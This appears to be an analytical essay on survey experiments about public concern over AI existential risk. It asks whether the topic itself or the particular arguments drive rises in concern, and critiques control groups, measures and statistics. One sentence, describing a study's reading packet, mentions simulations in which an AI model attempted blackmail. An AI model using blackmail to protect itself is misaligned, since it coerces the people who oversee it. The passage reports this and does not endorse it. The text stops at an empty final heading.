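# Topic Exposure and Argument Content as Causes of Rising Concern about AI Risk

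## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI risk concern is how worried a person is that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. Researchers who study it usually give people an article, a video or a short argument and ask for their views before and after. People tend to report more concern afterwards. Some of these studies also found little difference between one text and another. Does it matter much, then, which text someone sends to a sceptical friend, or which article a campaign pays to promote?

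A good deal of work assumes that the choice of argument matters. The *AI Safety Arguments Competition* offered $20,000 in prizes for paragraphs and one-liners that would convince policymakers, technology executives or machine learning researchers that the risk is real. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. The company rewrote its script between the rounds, and it reports that replacing warnings from company leaders with the story of a real incident persuaded more people. If the choice of argument hardly matters, people could put much of this effort into something else, such as reaching more readers.

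### What the arguments assert

An argument for AI risk gives reasons to believe that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents each argument as a short chain of premises. The "second species" argument is that humans dominate other animals because humans think and coordinate better, so an AI with better abilities than ours would come to dominate us. The "catastrophic tools" argument is that AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and make them available to more people, so building it endangers humanity.

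These two arguments have little in common beyond their conclusion. A reader who finds a machine takeover absurd may still worry about people misusing a new weapon. So one might expect some arguments to persuade far better than others, at least with particular readers.

### How researchers measure concern

The simplest measure of concern is a rating. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to inform the public about existential risks, asked 350 people in the United States to rate their concern from 0 to 10 before and after seeing one of seven news items. Other studies ask for a probability. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience of a talk at Harvard how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Respondents chose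 among seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. A third measure is agreement with a statement. The same survey asked people how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The measures are not interchangeable. In the Harvard audience, 73% already agreed strongly with the statement before the talk, so most people could not move up on that scale, though they could still raise their probability. A high probability also need not come with much worry. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The form of the question matters too. AI Impacts' *What happens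 if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that people gave substantially lower probabilities when they clicked on ranges, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low answers look acceptable.

The Existential Risk Observatory has also measured awareness by asking people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a hundred years and counting as aware anyone who mentions AI unprompted. A text could easily lead readers to list AI without making them any more anxious about it.

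### The four premises

The case against fussing over arguments runs as follows:

1. Serious texts on AI risk raise concern.
2. The best argument raises it little more than the others do.
3. So the topic, and not the argument, causes most of the rise.
4. So effort spent on choosing arguments is largely wasted.

The studies suggest this chain of inference, but the researchers who ran them do not draw it themselves. Wilson, who advocates public outreach on AI risk, comes closest. He gave each of 100 people one of four short texts, and 79% said the reading had made them more concerned. He found no statistically significant difference between the texts, but he concluded that larger studies should look for the most effective message, which is nearly the opposite of the fourth premise. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found similar effects across contrasting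 readings and attributed this to the settled worldviews of the experts he surveyed. Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, state the first premise almost word for word ("Reading any of the stories increased concern"). They then report evidence against the second, since stories about an individual victim raised concern more than statistical ones.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. To show that serious texts raise concern, a study must ask the same questions of people who read one and similar people who did not, then compare their answers. To show that the best argument is little better than the rest, a study must test several arguments, each with a large number of readers. It also needs an equivalence test, which checks whether two effects differ by less than a margin the researchers set in advance. Failing to find a statistically significant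 difference is not enough, because a small study can miss a difference that matters. Similar results for the tested arguments are also weak evidence about arguments that were not tested.

Showing that the topic causes most of the rise in concern requires testing a text that warns people about AI without giving reasons. Equal results from several arguments are not enough, because the reasons in them might have no effect or might all be good and about equally strong. Whether choosing between arguments is wasted effort depends on how much effort the choice takes, how many people will read the text, and whether the sender wants a higher rating.

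### Random assignment and control texts

In a before-and-after design, the same people answer the same question before and after a text. The before-and-after change is the difference between their two answers, whatever caused it. Kestin and Soares used this design without a comparison group. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average probability they gave for catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just sat through a talk about extinction may feel social pressure to give a higher number. Psychologists call this kind of pressure a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and adjust their answers to match.

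Random assignment deals with part of the problem. Because chance decides which text each participant reads, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including age, politics and prior knowledge of AI. Any later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce must then come from the texts.

A control text is given to the comparison group and leaves out whatever the study is testing. Studies vary widely in what they leave out. For Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave some readers an essay that had nothing to do with AI risk. Field used a news article about AI that mentions neither human-level AI nor existential risk. AI Impacts used a sham argument, a text that poses as an argument for AI risk but gives no relevant reason for it. Its first line introduced an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity,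 but the rest was a case that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Some experiments give the comparison group no persuasion at all. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people in the United Kingdom rated political opinions before and after talking to a chatbot. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these people's final opinions with those of a group that had no persuasive conversation.

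### What a before-and-after change contains

A rise in concern after someone reads an argument for AI risk can come from four sources.

- Being asked twice. The first question may set people thinking, or they may simply fail to repeat themselves. AI Impacts found more movement in both directions when people answered with a slider, where it is hard to hit the same number again.
- Reading about AI at all, even in a text with nothing alarming in it.
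- Being told that AI is dangerous.
- Being given reasons to believe it.

Topic exposure means being led to think about AI risk and told that it is serious, apart from any reasons for thinking so. Argument content is the particular reasons that a text gives. Demand effects are not listed separately because they can occur with any of the four, although an explicit warning would probably reveal the researcher's hopes more clearly than a neutral article would.

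The line between topic exposure and argument content is a little blurred. A survey question that mentions human extinction already exposes people to the topic, so even participants who are given nothing to read get a little exposure. Expert opinion is harder to classify, but it belongs with argument content, because the testimony of people who know a field is a reason to believe them, and AI Impacts includes it among the ten arguments. This holds even though "Many AI researchers see a real chance of extinction" describes no mechanism by which AI would do harm, and a casual reader may hear only a warning with some authority behind it. A clean test therefore needs a bare warning that cites nobody.

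### An invented example

Suppose people are randomly assigned to four groups and rate their concern about AI risk twice on a 100-point scale. Three of the groups read a text between the ratings. In this invented example, concern rises by 1 point among people who read nothing, by 2 among those who read a neutral text about AI, by 5 among those who read a bare warning that AI is dangerous, and by 7 among those who read an argument for AI risk, which contains the same warning together with reasons.

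Subtracting each figure from the next shows that being asked twice adds 1 point, reading about AI adds 1, the warning adds 3 and the reasons add 2. Topic exposure, which covers the reading and the warning, therefore adds 4 points, and argument content, which is the reasons, adds 2. A study's result would depend on which groups it included.

| Comparison | Reported effect | Sources included |
|---|---|---|
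| Argument readers, before and after | +7 | All four |
| Argument against no text | +6 | Reading about AI, the warning, the reasons |
| Argument against neutral AI text | +5 | The warning, the reasons |
| Argument against bare warning | +2 | The reasons |
| Bare warning against no text | +4 | Reading about AI, the warning |

Every figure in the table is correct, and a newspaper could report any of the first four as "the effect of the argument". Only the comparison with a bare warning isolates the effect of argument content, and only the last row isolates the effect of topic exposure. The third premise would be true with these numbers, because exposure accounts for 4 of the 6 points that reading the argument adds.

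The subtraction assumes that the effects of the sources simply add up, which may not be true. Some readers might dismiss a warning on its own but take it seriously when a reason follows. Part of the effect would then come from the combination, not from the warning or the reason alone.

Real experiments show the same dependence on the control. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on science funding with 1,007 participants. One group used an AI system to write a story in which funding cuts delayed their own appointment with a medical specialist. A second group read a ready-made story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, and a third used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Writing the personal story made the issue feel closer to people's own lives by 0.36 standard deviations (a unit based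 on how widely answers vary) compared with reading the ready-made story, and by 0.80 compared with the unrelated writing. The larger figure includes any effect of thinking about the subject at all, while the smaller one includes any effect of writing a story instead of reading one. A second experiment, on attacks against satellites, found similar differences of 0.38 and 0.90.

### Why comparing two arguments cannot isolate exposure

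Now add to the invented example a second argument, which also produces a rise of 7 points. A study that compares only the two arguments reports a difference of zero. It is tempting to conclude that the topic did the work, but the zero would have appeared in any case. Both groups answered twice, both read about AI and both received the warning, so all of that cancels. In symbols, if *q* is the effect of being asked twice, *t* of reading about AI, *w* of the warning, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ of the two sets of reasons, then

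(*q* + *t* + *w* + *r*₁) − (*q* + *t* + *w* + *r*₂) = *r*₁ − *r*₂.

Neither *t* nor *w* appears in the result, so the difference between the arguments would be zero however much the bare warning had raised concern. If the warning had raised it by only 2 points, the same as the neutral text, the reasons in each argument would have added 5 points, more than twice as much as exposure. If the warning had raised it by the full 7, the reasons would have added nothing.

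A gap between the two arguments does not refute the claim about exposure, just as a tie does not prove it. If the second argument had produced a rise of only 5 points, its reasons would have added nothing to the effect of the warning, and the two arguments would differ by 2 points. Topic exposure would still account for most of the rise in both groups.

The comparison between arguments is still the useful one for someone choosing which of two texts to send, provided that both contain the warning. The bare-warning group matters to someone choosing between a carefully reasoned article and a single sentence saying that AI is dangerous.

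## Before-and-after studies of news articles, op-eds and videos

Several studies of AI risk concern had no comparison group, so they can measure only the total change among people who read or watched something, which is the first row of that table. The Existential Risk Observatory ran two early ones. The first dates from December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the second from April 2023.

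Alexia Georgiadis carried out the first study. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023), by the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, describes its methods and main results. Ten groups of 50 adults living in the United States or the Netherlands took part through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Each group answered questions, read or watched one item, and then answered again.

The items were ordinary media. Three were videos: a compilation of Elon Musk's warnings, an episode by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race. Four were English-language articles from CNBC (also about Hawking), Salon, Vox and the Washington Post. The other three came from the Dutch newspapers AD and Trouw.

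Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Observatory also measured the share of participants who became more aware of the risk, using a rule explained below. That share averaged 40% and ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Videos had a larger effect than articles, and women's responses changed more than men's. Support for military involvement in AI development did not rise.

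### The second round, item by item

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven new items and added the 0-to-10 rating of concern. CNN interviewed the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must pause. On CNBC, Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, argued for a six-month pause. In the Economist's video *How to stop AI going rogue* (2023), one of the magazine's correspondents explains what could go wrong. Time published two of the pieces, one by Barten and Roman Yampolskiy on why uncontrollable AI looked more likely than ever, and one by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for AI development to be shut down. The other two items were from Fox News: an article about an AI "godfather" who thought human extinction "not inconceivable", and a video about the White House's response to such worries.

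| Item | People whose awareness rose | Rise in mean probability of extinction (points) | Rise in mean concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, video | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
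| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

The items rank differently on the two measures. Yudkowsky's essay ranks first on probability but not on concern, and the Fox News video ranks last on concern but matches The Economist on probability. A few people may account for some of this difference. In a group of 50, one person who moves from 5% to 95% raises the mean by 1.8 points but barely affects the median (the middle answer). The Observatory found that the median moved least for CNN, both Fox News items and the Barten and Yampolskiy piece, and suggested that a few very high answers had raised the means for CNN and Fox News.

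The Fox News video may come nearest to a warning without reasons. It shares its title with Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, in which the reporter Peter Doocy questions the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre. Doocy cited Yudkowsky's prediction that building a superhumanly smart AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and she answered with a laugh. If participants saw that exchange, they heard an alarming claim with little to support it, yet their average probability still rose by about 8 points. Yudkowsky's own essay, which had room for reasons, raised the average probability by 11 points and concern by 1.3, compared with 0.7 for the video.

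These results come from two different groups of 50 people, and the Observatory does not report assigning people to items at random. The clip also contains more than a warning, since it names an expert and mentions that many researchers agree with him. The results therefore may not mean that the warning caused most of the change in probability estimates and that the reasons added more to concern.

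The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI* also reports the participants' answers to policy questions. (It gives the number of participants as 300, not 350, and doesn't explain the difference.) On average, the share who thought AI laboratories should stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the government to impose such a pause if the laboratories were slow rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a voluntary pause was highest, at 54%, after the CNN and CNBC items, the two whose titles call for a pause. Participants may have adopted the proposal they had just heard, which would be an effect of content, or they may have repeated it to a researcher who seemed to favour it. In a Fox News group, the share answering yes fell.

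### How the Observatory scored awareness

The Observatory's awareness scores come from an open question that asked participants to list three possible causes of human extinction, with the most probable first. Otto explains in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that "robots" and "computers" counted as naming AI but "technology" did not. The Observatory scored a person's awareness as raised if they named AI only after the item or ranked it higher than before. The 52% for The Economist is therefore the share of viewers who changed in one of these two ways, rather than the share who ended up aware of the risk.

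People who left AI in the same position, or omitted it both times, counted as showing no effect. Georgiadis applied a similar rule to the probability question, counting a higher second answer as an effect and an unchanged or lower one as no effect. In a comment on Otto's summary, Vasco Grilo objected that this rule counts a negative effect as no effect and treats a tiny rise the same as an enormous one.

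He was right. The rule counts people who lower their estimates as unaffected, so it could mislead. Suppose 20 out of 50 people raise their estimates by 10 points. The score is 40% if the other 30 repeat their first answers, and also if 20 of those 30 lower their estimates by 10 points, which would leave the average unchanged. At the Harvard event, for which Kestin and Soares published the movement in both directions, 29 people chose a higher range of probability afterwards, 54 chose the same range and 6 chose a lower one. The Observatory's rule would give that event a score of 33% and count the 6 as unaffected.

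Averages do not have this problem, because decreases lower them. Otto replied to Grilo that the full paper also compares mean changes. The rise from 13.5% to 20.3% is a mean change, so it already accounts for anyone who became less worried.

The list of three events has a different problem. Someone who ranks AI fourth, behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, is counted as unaware, and a slight change of mind would get them counted as aware. Someone who ranks AI first at the start cannot show any increase. That ceiling hardly mattered in these studies, because only about 7% of people named AI at the start of the first round and 12% at the start of the second. It would matter more today, when the starting figure is higher. Otto himself calls the method rough and says some participants do not take every question seriously.

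### Longer pieces and trusted outlets

The Existential Risk Observatory then combined its seven new items with the seven English-language items from the first round and looked for features associated with effectiveness. Longer articles generally raised awareness in more people, although the Washington Post piece was about as long as the Salon piece and did much worse. Length was less closely linked to effectiveness for videos, and the CNN segment about Hawking did far better than its length would predict.

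Awareness also rose more in groups shown items from more trusted outlets. More than 80% of the relevant participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. CNN again did better than expected from this pattern, and the Washington Post did worse. The pattern held only partly for probability, since the Fox News video did about as well as The Economist, while Barten and Yampolskiy's article in Time, a trusted outlet, was among the least effective items tested. The Observatory acknowledges the conflict and asks for more data.

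More data of the same kind would not show which features make an item effective, because the items differ in many ways at once. Geoffrey Miller, one of Otto's readers, suggested that the CNN segment succeeded because of Hawking's reputation as a genius. Jakub Kraus, another reader, replied that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking but had unremarkable effects, and that most of the CNN segment was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, a very smooth speaker. Either could be right, or the segment may have succeeded for a reason neither mentioned.

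Trust has the same problem as an explanation. Fox News was the least trusted outlet, but its video was also apparently a clip of a press secretary laughing at the worry, which would probably alarm people less than The Economist's explanation regardless of the outlet. Peter Wildeford pointed out in the same discussion that Prolific's participants are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A more conservative group might have ranked the outlets differently on trust. Being convinced by an item may also have led people to report more trust in the outlet that carried it.

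Researchers could test for an effect of trust by showing everyone the same article and randomly varying only the masthead. They could test for an effect of length by comparing the full article with a shortened version. But even a proven effect of length would do little to distinguish topic exposure from argument content, because a longer article both keeps people on the subject for longer and gives them more arguments.

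### Asking people whether they have changed

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 participants a text and then asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI, rather than measuring their concern before and after. Of the participants, 79% said they were more concerned (27% slightly, 31% moderately and 21% much more), 19% reported no change and 2% said they were less concerned. Participants took an average of three minutes and one second, including the time to answer the questions and enter payment details.

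Each text had 25 readers. To compare the texts, Wilson scored the answers from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned".

| Text | Average time | More concerned | Much more concerned | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings from experts | 1:37 | 80% | 24% | 1.52 |
| AI pursues goals literally and seeks resources | 3:05 | 72% | 16% | 1.24 |
| Humans as an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a company | 3:11 | 80% | 8% | 1.36 |
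| Story of a gradual loss of control | 4:11 | 84% | 36% | 1.88 |

The story took the longest and scored highest, but the expert warnings took the least time and scored second highest, so these results do not follow the Observatory's link with length in any simple way.

Asking people whether they have changed tends to overstate the change. The question implies that the reading might have had an effect, and three of the five possible answers report increased concern. If people had answered at random, 60% would have been counted as more concerned, with an average score of 1.0. The actual figures, 79% and 1.5, are clearly higher, but 79% is much closer to 60% than to zero.

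People may also misjudge how much their own concern has changed. To answer accurately, they have to compare how worried they are now with how worried they were three minutes earlier. It is easier to judge whether the text was alarming, and some may answer that question instead. Someone who already rated the danger at 9 out of 10 and enjoyed seeing the case well put might sincerely tick "more concerned" but still give a 9 on a second rating. Because Wilson didn't measure concern beforehand, nobody can tell how much a "moderately more concerned" reader's rating would have changed.

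The method has one advantage over measuring twice. Participants have no first answer to remember, so they cannot repeat it to look consistent, and researchers cannot mistake a random error in one answer for a change.

Twenty of Wilson's participants were friends and family, whom he thanks for tolerating months of talk about AI risk. They had an obvious motive to please him by saying they were more concerned, but they cannot account for the result, because even if all 20 said so, at least 59 of the 80 strangers (74%) did too.

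Wilson reports an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228 and mistakenly takes it to mean that the reading had a moderate impact on concern. The statistic compares the spread between the four groups' averages with the spread of answers inside each group, so it measures how much the texts differed from one another in their effects. It would have been zero if all four texts had raised concern by the same large amount.

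### What a comparison group would have removed

Repeated questioning may account for part of every figure from the two studies. The Observatory's first round of questions included one about the probability of human extinction caused by AI, so everyone had AI in mind by the end of it, and some would remember it when asked again to list extinction events. If the second study had included an eighth group that watched a cooking video between the two rounds, some of its members would probably have added AI to their lists the second time.

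Using a cooking video as the control would not completely remove demand effects, because its viewers would be less able than viewers of the CNN video to guess what result the researcher hoped for. A video that seemed to be about AI risk but gave no reasons for concern would create nearly the same expectation as the CNN video, so it would be a better control for demand effects.

Extreme answers also tend to move back toward the middle when people are asked again, which statisticians call regression to the mean. This happens because answers vary partly by chance. A person whose settled view is around 10% might carelessly type 0 the first time and will probably type something higher the next. If researchers pick out the people who began lowest and report that these sceptics moved most, part of that movement would have happened anyway. The same effect inflates any count of increases, particularly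 near the bottom of a scale, where answers have little room to fall.

However, regression to the mean cannot explain the rise in the average. When a group is not selected based on its first answers, people whose first answers were too low by chance balance those whose first answers were too high. The means in both studies are therefore more trustworthy than the counts.

None of these designs can separate topic exposure from argument content either, because none included a bare warning, such as one sentence saying that AI might be catastrophic. Georgiadis and Wilson could have added one cheaply. Wilson paid $125.71 for his 80 strangers, so 20 more to read the warning would have cost him about $31.

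### Why the studies still count as evidence

A strength of the Observatory's work is that it tested material people actually encounter. Its items came from CNN, Time and Fox News, with their presenters, headlines and branding, whereas a paragraph written for an experiment may have quite different effects outside it. The Observatory also published results unfavourable to itself, including that its own director's article in Time came joint last on probability.

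In the second round, mean concern and mean probability rose for all seven items. If each item had been equally likely to raise or lower concern, all seven would raise it by luck once in 128 tries, so chance alone is a poor explanation. The consistency is not evidence against repeated questioning or demand effects, which would push every group in the same direction.

It also explains the awareness scores poorly. If the 7% of people who named AI at the start of the first round did so at random, and everyone had a 7% chance of naming it each time, about 6.5% would have named it only the second time. The lowest-scoring item in that study scored 26%.

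Comparing the items gives a rough upper limit on the effect of causes shared by all the groups. Being asked twice should raise concern by about the same amount in every group. If it does, and if the Fox News video did not itself lower concern on average, repeated questioning added at most 0.7 points, the increase in that group. At least 0.8 of the 1.5-point increase after CNN and The Economist would then come from something about those items. This limit is uncertain, because with 50 people in each group the smallest of the seven increases is probably small partly by chance, and because a more forceful item may also make the researcher's hopes more obvious. The comparison also doesn't show whether the extra 0.8 points came from better reasons or a more insistent warning.

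## Tests against texts that contain no argument for AI risk

A comparison group can answer some of the questions that the before-and-after studies left open, but how much it can answer depends on what its members read. In three studies of the general public, the comparison group read a sham argument, neutral articles about AI, or nothing. The sham argument warned about AI but gave no reasons. The neutral articles discussed AI without the warning, and people who read nothing saw only the survey questions.

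### The sham argument about music

Grace and Young (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, describe four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Grace and Young had written AI Impacts' list of ten arguments and wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also fail with the public. Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, then read one of the ten arguments or the sham text about music production. Participants said whether they understood the text and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again.

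In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same probability both times, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. This is small compared with the rises of more than 6 points in the Observatory's first study and at the Harvard talk, and it could be due to chance. Of the 500 participants, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If those who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time.

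The arguments may have been too short to change participants' concern much. On AI Impacts' list, the whole "large impacts" argument is that AI will have very large effects on society and that large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. All participants had also just answered a question about AI causing extinction, so some of their exposure to the topic came before the first measurement, and its effect could not show up as a change.

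The sham argument was third worst of the eleven texts at raising readers' probabilities, behind eight of the ten real arguments, as one would expect if reasons have some effect. But each text had only about 45 readers, of whom roughly nine would have raised their probability and seven lowered it. Even if all eleven texts had worked equally well, the sham would have landed in the bottom three 27% of the time.

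The sham was also the third most compelling text. Grace and Young take this as some evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise, but it may be weaker evidence than they think. All eleven texts scored between 2 and 3 on average, so the sham's lead over the lower-ranked texts could be tiny. The question also didn't specify what the argument was supposed to be compelling for. A participant could reasonably find it convincing that AI will contribute to music, give the text a 4, and not change their estimate of the chance of extinction. The sham's two ranks fit this explanation fairly well.

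The sham argument controls well for demand effects, and its first line gives readers a mild warning. But readers who are told there is an argument for a conclusion and then get a hopeless one may decide that the conclusion is poorly supported. The sham would then raise concern less than a bare warning would, and comparing it with a real argument would overstate the effect of the real argument's reasons.

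### Which of the ten arguments did best

The three arguments that raised probabilities the most were about familiar human processes getting out of control: "human non-alignment" (AI could give some people the power to create a future that everyone else would find catastrophic), "catastrophic tools", and "loss of control via speed" (events could move too fast for people to make meaningful choices). The next three were about dangerous new agents: "second species", "competent non-aligned agents" (capable AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human welfare), and "loss of control via inferiority" (people will hand most decisions to AI systems that are better at making them).

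The bottom five were the sham, expert opinion, "large impacts", "powerful black boxes" (nobody understands the mechanisms inside AI systems) and "multi-agent dynamics" (AI will intensify harmful competition).

With 45 readers per text, the exact order means little. But Grace and Young report that they considered the sham, black boxes, large impacts and multi-agent dynamics the worst, and all four ended up in the bottom five. A random ordering would put them there about once in 66 tries. This is some evidence that arguments differ in their effects and that people who know the subject can partly predict how. The evidence would be stronger if Grace and Young had published their own ranking before running the polls, because it is easy to remember having disliked an argument after seeing it do badly.

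The argument from expert opinion did worst, which surprised Grace and Young because people constantly cite experts when defending worries about AI in public. One of their readers noticed a likely explanation. The argument gives 5% as an example of the substantial probability that experts assign to extinction, but the median participant in the polls began at 11%. At least half of the participants were therefore already more worried than the experts in the example, and would have had to lower their estimates to agree with them.

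So we can learn little from this result about expert testimony in general. In Wilson's survey, a text made up of expert warnings scored second out of four. Readers may respond quite differently to "experts are alarmed" and "experts say 5%", although both are appeals to expert opinion.

### Adding counterarguments

In the first of the four polls, each argument came with a short list of counterarguments. Grace and Young report results for 40 people, of whom 21 lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. If the 28 who changed their probability had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split this uneven would happen about once in 80 tries. Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth polls, and probabilities rose overall.

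AI Impacts' list includes serious counterarguments, such as the reply that the "human non-alignment" argument applies to anything that empowers people and so does not show that AI is unusually dangerous. It also includes more playful ones, such as the reply to the "second species" argument that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them.

The people in the first poll considered AI and human extinction just as the later participants did, but most of those who changed their answers became less worried. This is evidence against the view that raising the topic is enough to increase concern. The direction of the change seems to have depended on what the text said about the danger.

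The reversal does not show that respondents weighed the objections, because they may only have noticed that objections existed. A text with arguments on both sides is also a weaker warning than a one-sided text and makes it harder to guess what answer the researchers want, so a weaker demand effect could explain some of the reversal. Grace and Young also changed the text between polls instead of randomly assigning people to versions with and without counterarguments. One reader of their post suggested following each counterargument with a reply. It would also be useful to add a sham counterargument, perhaps about music, to test whether any objection at all would lower people's estimates.

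### How far to trust the polls

Grace and Young call their work "small and scrappy" and say they did no careful analysis or error checking. Some of the answers support this description. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness but then cut their probability from 26% to 0%. Grace and Young found combinations like this hard to interpret unless many of the changes were noise.

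The answer format also makes the results harder to interpret. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range, such as 5 to 25%. Those who clicked buttons changed their answers about as often as those who typed, which is odd because someone who went from 8% to 20% would have clicked the same button both times.

To average the answers, Grace and Young replaced each range with something like its geometric mean, the square root of the product of its two ends. An answer of "1 to 5%" then counts as about 2% and "5 to 25%" as about 11%, so moving from the first to the second counts as a rise of about 9 points. With ordinary midpoints, the same move would count as 12 points. An average rise of 1.3 points is small enough for choices like this to matter.

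### Neutral articles about AI

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, as something that "thinks" or "decides", changes what people believe about it, and found little sign that it does. The study also included a group who read explicit warnings about AI, to check that one reading session could change anyone's mind. It therefore also compares warnings with neutral texts, though this was not its purpose.

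The researchers recruited people in the United States with no background in computer science or AI and randomly assigned each person a packet of excerpts from three published articles. Four versions of the packet were neutral. Two explained language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and two explained recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each technology, one version described the system in human-like terms and the other avoided them.

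The fifth packet, called Doomsday, drew on an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper report about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the danger, and an account of simulations in which Anthropic's model Claude attempted blackmail. Participants answered three questions about each article. The researchers kept the 815 people who got at least seven of the nine right, 97 of whom had read the Doomsday packet.

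Hou and colleagues report most of their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, one hypothesis was that the average answer did not change, and the other was that it changed by some unknown amount, with small changes more likely than large ones. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if there was a change as if there was none. The researchers treat values above 10 as strong evidence of a change, and values between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

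After reading the warnings, people viewed AI's impact on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing, with average ratings falling by 0.40 and 0.32 on five-point scales. The Bayes factors, which measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the change, were 147,324 and 36.87. There was also moderate evidence that the warnings did not change people's views about AI replacing human workers, which suggests that they did more than make readers gloomy about AI in general.

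But the Bayes factor on loss of human control was an inconclusive 0.68. This is strange, because much of the warnings concerned losing control of AI.

### Comparing the warnings with the neutral packets

The survey questions explain the fall in agreement. To avoid repetition, the researchers used different statements about loss of control before and after the reading. The earlier statements were fairly mild, such as that humans may become overly reliant on AI for important decisions. The later ones were stronger, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI systems off. Agreement fell in every group, as it would if the later statements were harder to accept.

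The main analysis compared the later answers of people who read the warnings with their earlier ones, so it could not separate the effect of the packet from the effect of the harder statements. Comparing these readers with the neutral groups can separate the two effects, because everyone answered the same questions. Hou and colleagues give the averages for each group in an appendix. In the table below, each neutral cell has two figures, first for the version with human-like language and then for the version without it.

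| Change in average answer | Warnings | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.29, −0.41 | −0.75, −0.69 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.18, +0.27 | +0.16, +0.13 |
| Favourable view of AI's impact on society | −0.40 | +0.13, +0.13 | +0.10, +0.05 |

The warnings probably did raise concern about losing control, even though the earlier result was inconclusive. Agreement about loss of control fell by about 0.2 points less among readers of the warnings than among readers of the language-model packets, and by about 0.6 points less than among readers of the recommendation-system packets. If answers varied by similar amounts in all the groups, the smaller gap is a little over two standard errors, which would be unusual by chance, and the larger gap is about six.

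The two neutral topics also differed from each other by nearly 0.4 points. One article in the language-model packets was about how nobody fully understands these systems, and one of the later survey statements was that AI may act in ways that nobody fully understands, so some readers may just have been agreeing with what they had read. The article also comes close to AI Impacts' "powerful black boxes" argument, so the packets were not entirely free of reasons to worry. The difference therefore doesn't clearly show that reading about language models raises this concern more than warnings then add to it.

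On the other two measures, people who read neutral articles became slightly more positive about AI. Being asked twice and reading about AI without a warning therefore seem to have reduced concern rather than raising it. This means the before-and-after change among people who read warnings understated the warnings' effect. On AI's impact on society, that change was 0.40 points, whereas the difference from the neutral groups was about 0.50.

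However, the neutral articles may have been slightly favorable to AI. They included OpenAI's announcement of a new model and material from Nvidia, which sells AI chips. A drier text might not have made anyone more positive about AI.

The groups were also not perfectly matched. The reading test removed 38 of the 200 people who read one of the language-model packets but only 3 of the 100 who read the warnings. Those who read the warnings also began with the most favourable view of AI's impact, so regression to the mean may explain some of the fall in their answers. Comparing only the final answers shrinks the 0.50 gap on that question to about 0.31, which is still substantial.

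Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's substance may matter more than its style. That is a fair reading of their results, but "substance" here includes both a warning that AI is dangerous and reasons to believe it. The neutral packets contained no general warning, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the warning and the reasons. Field's test with experts has the same limitation, because its control article also contained no general warning.

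### Headlines without articles

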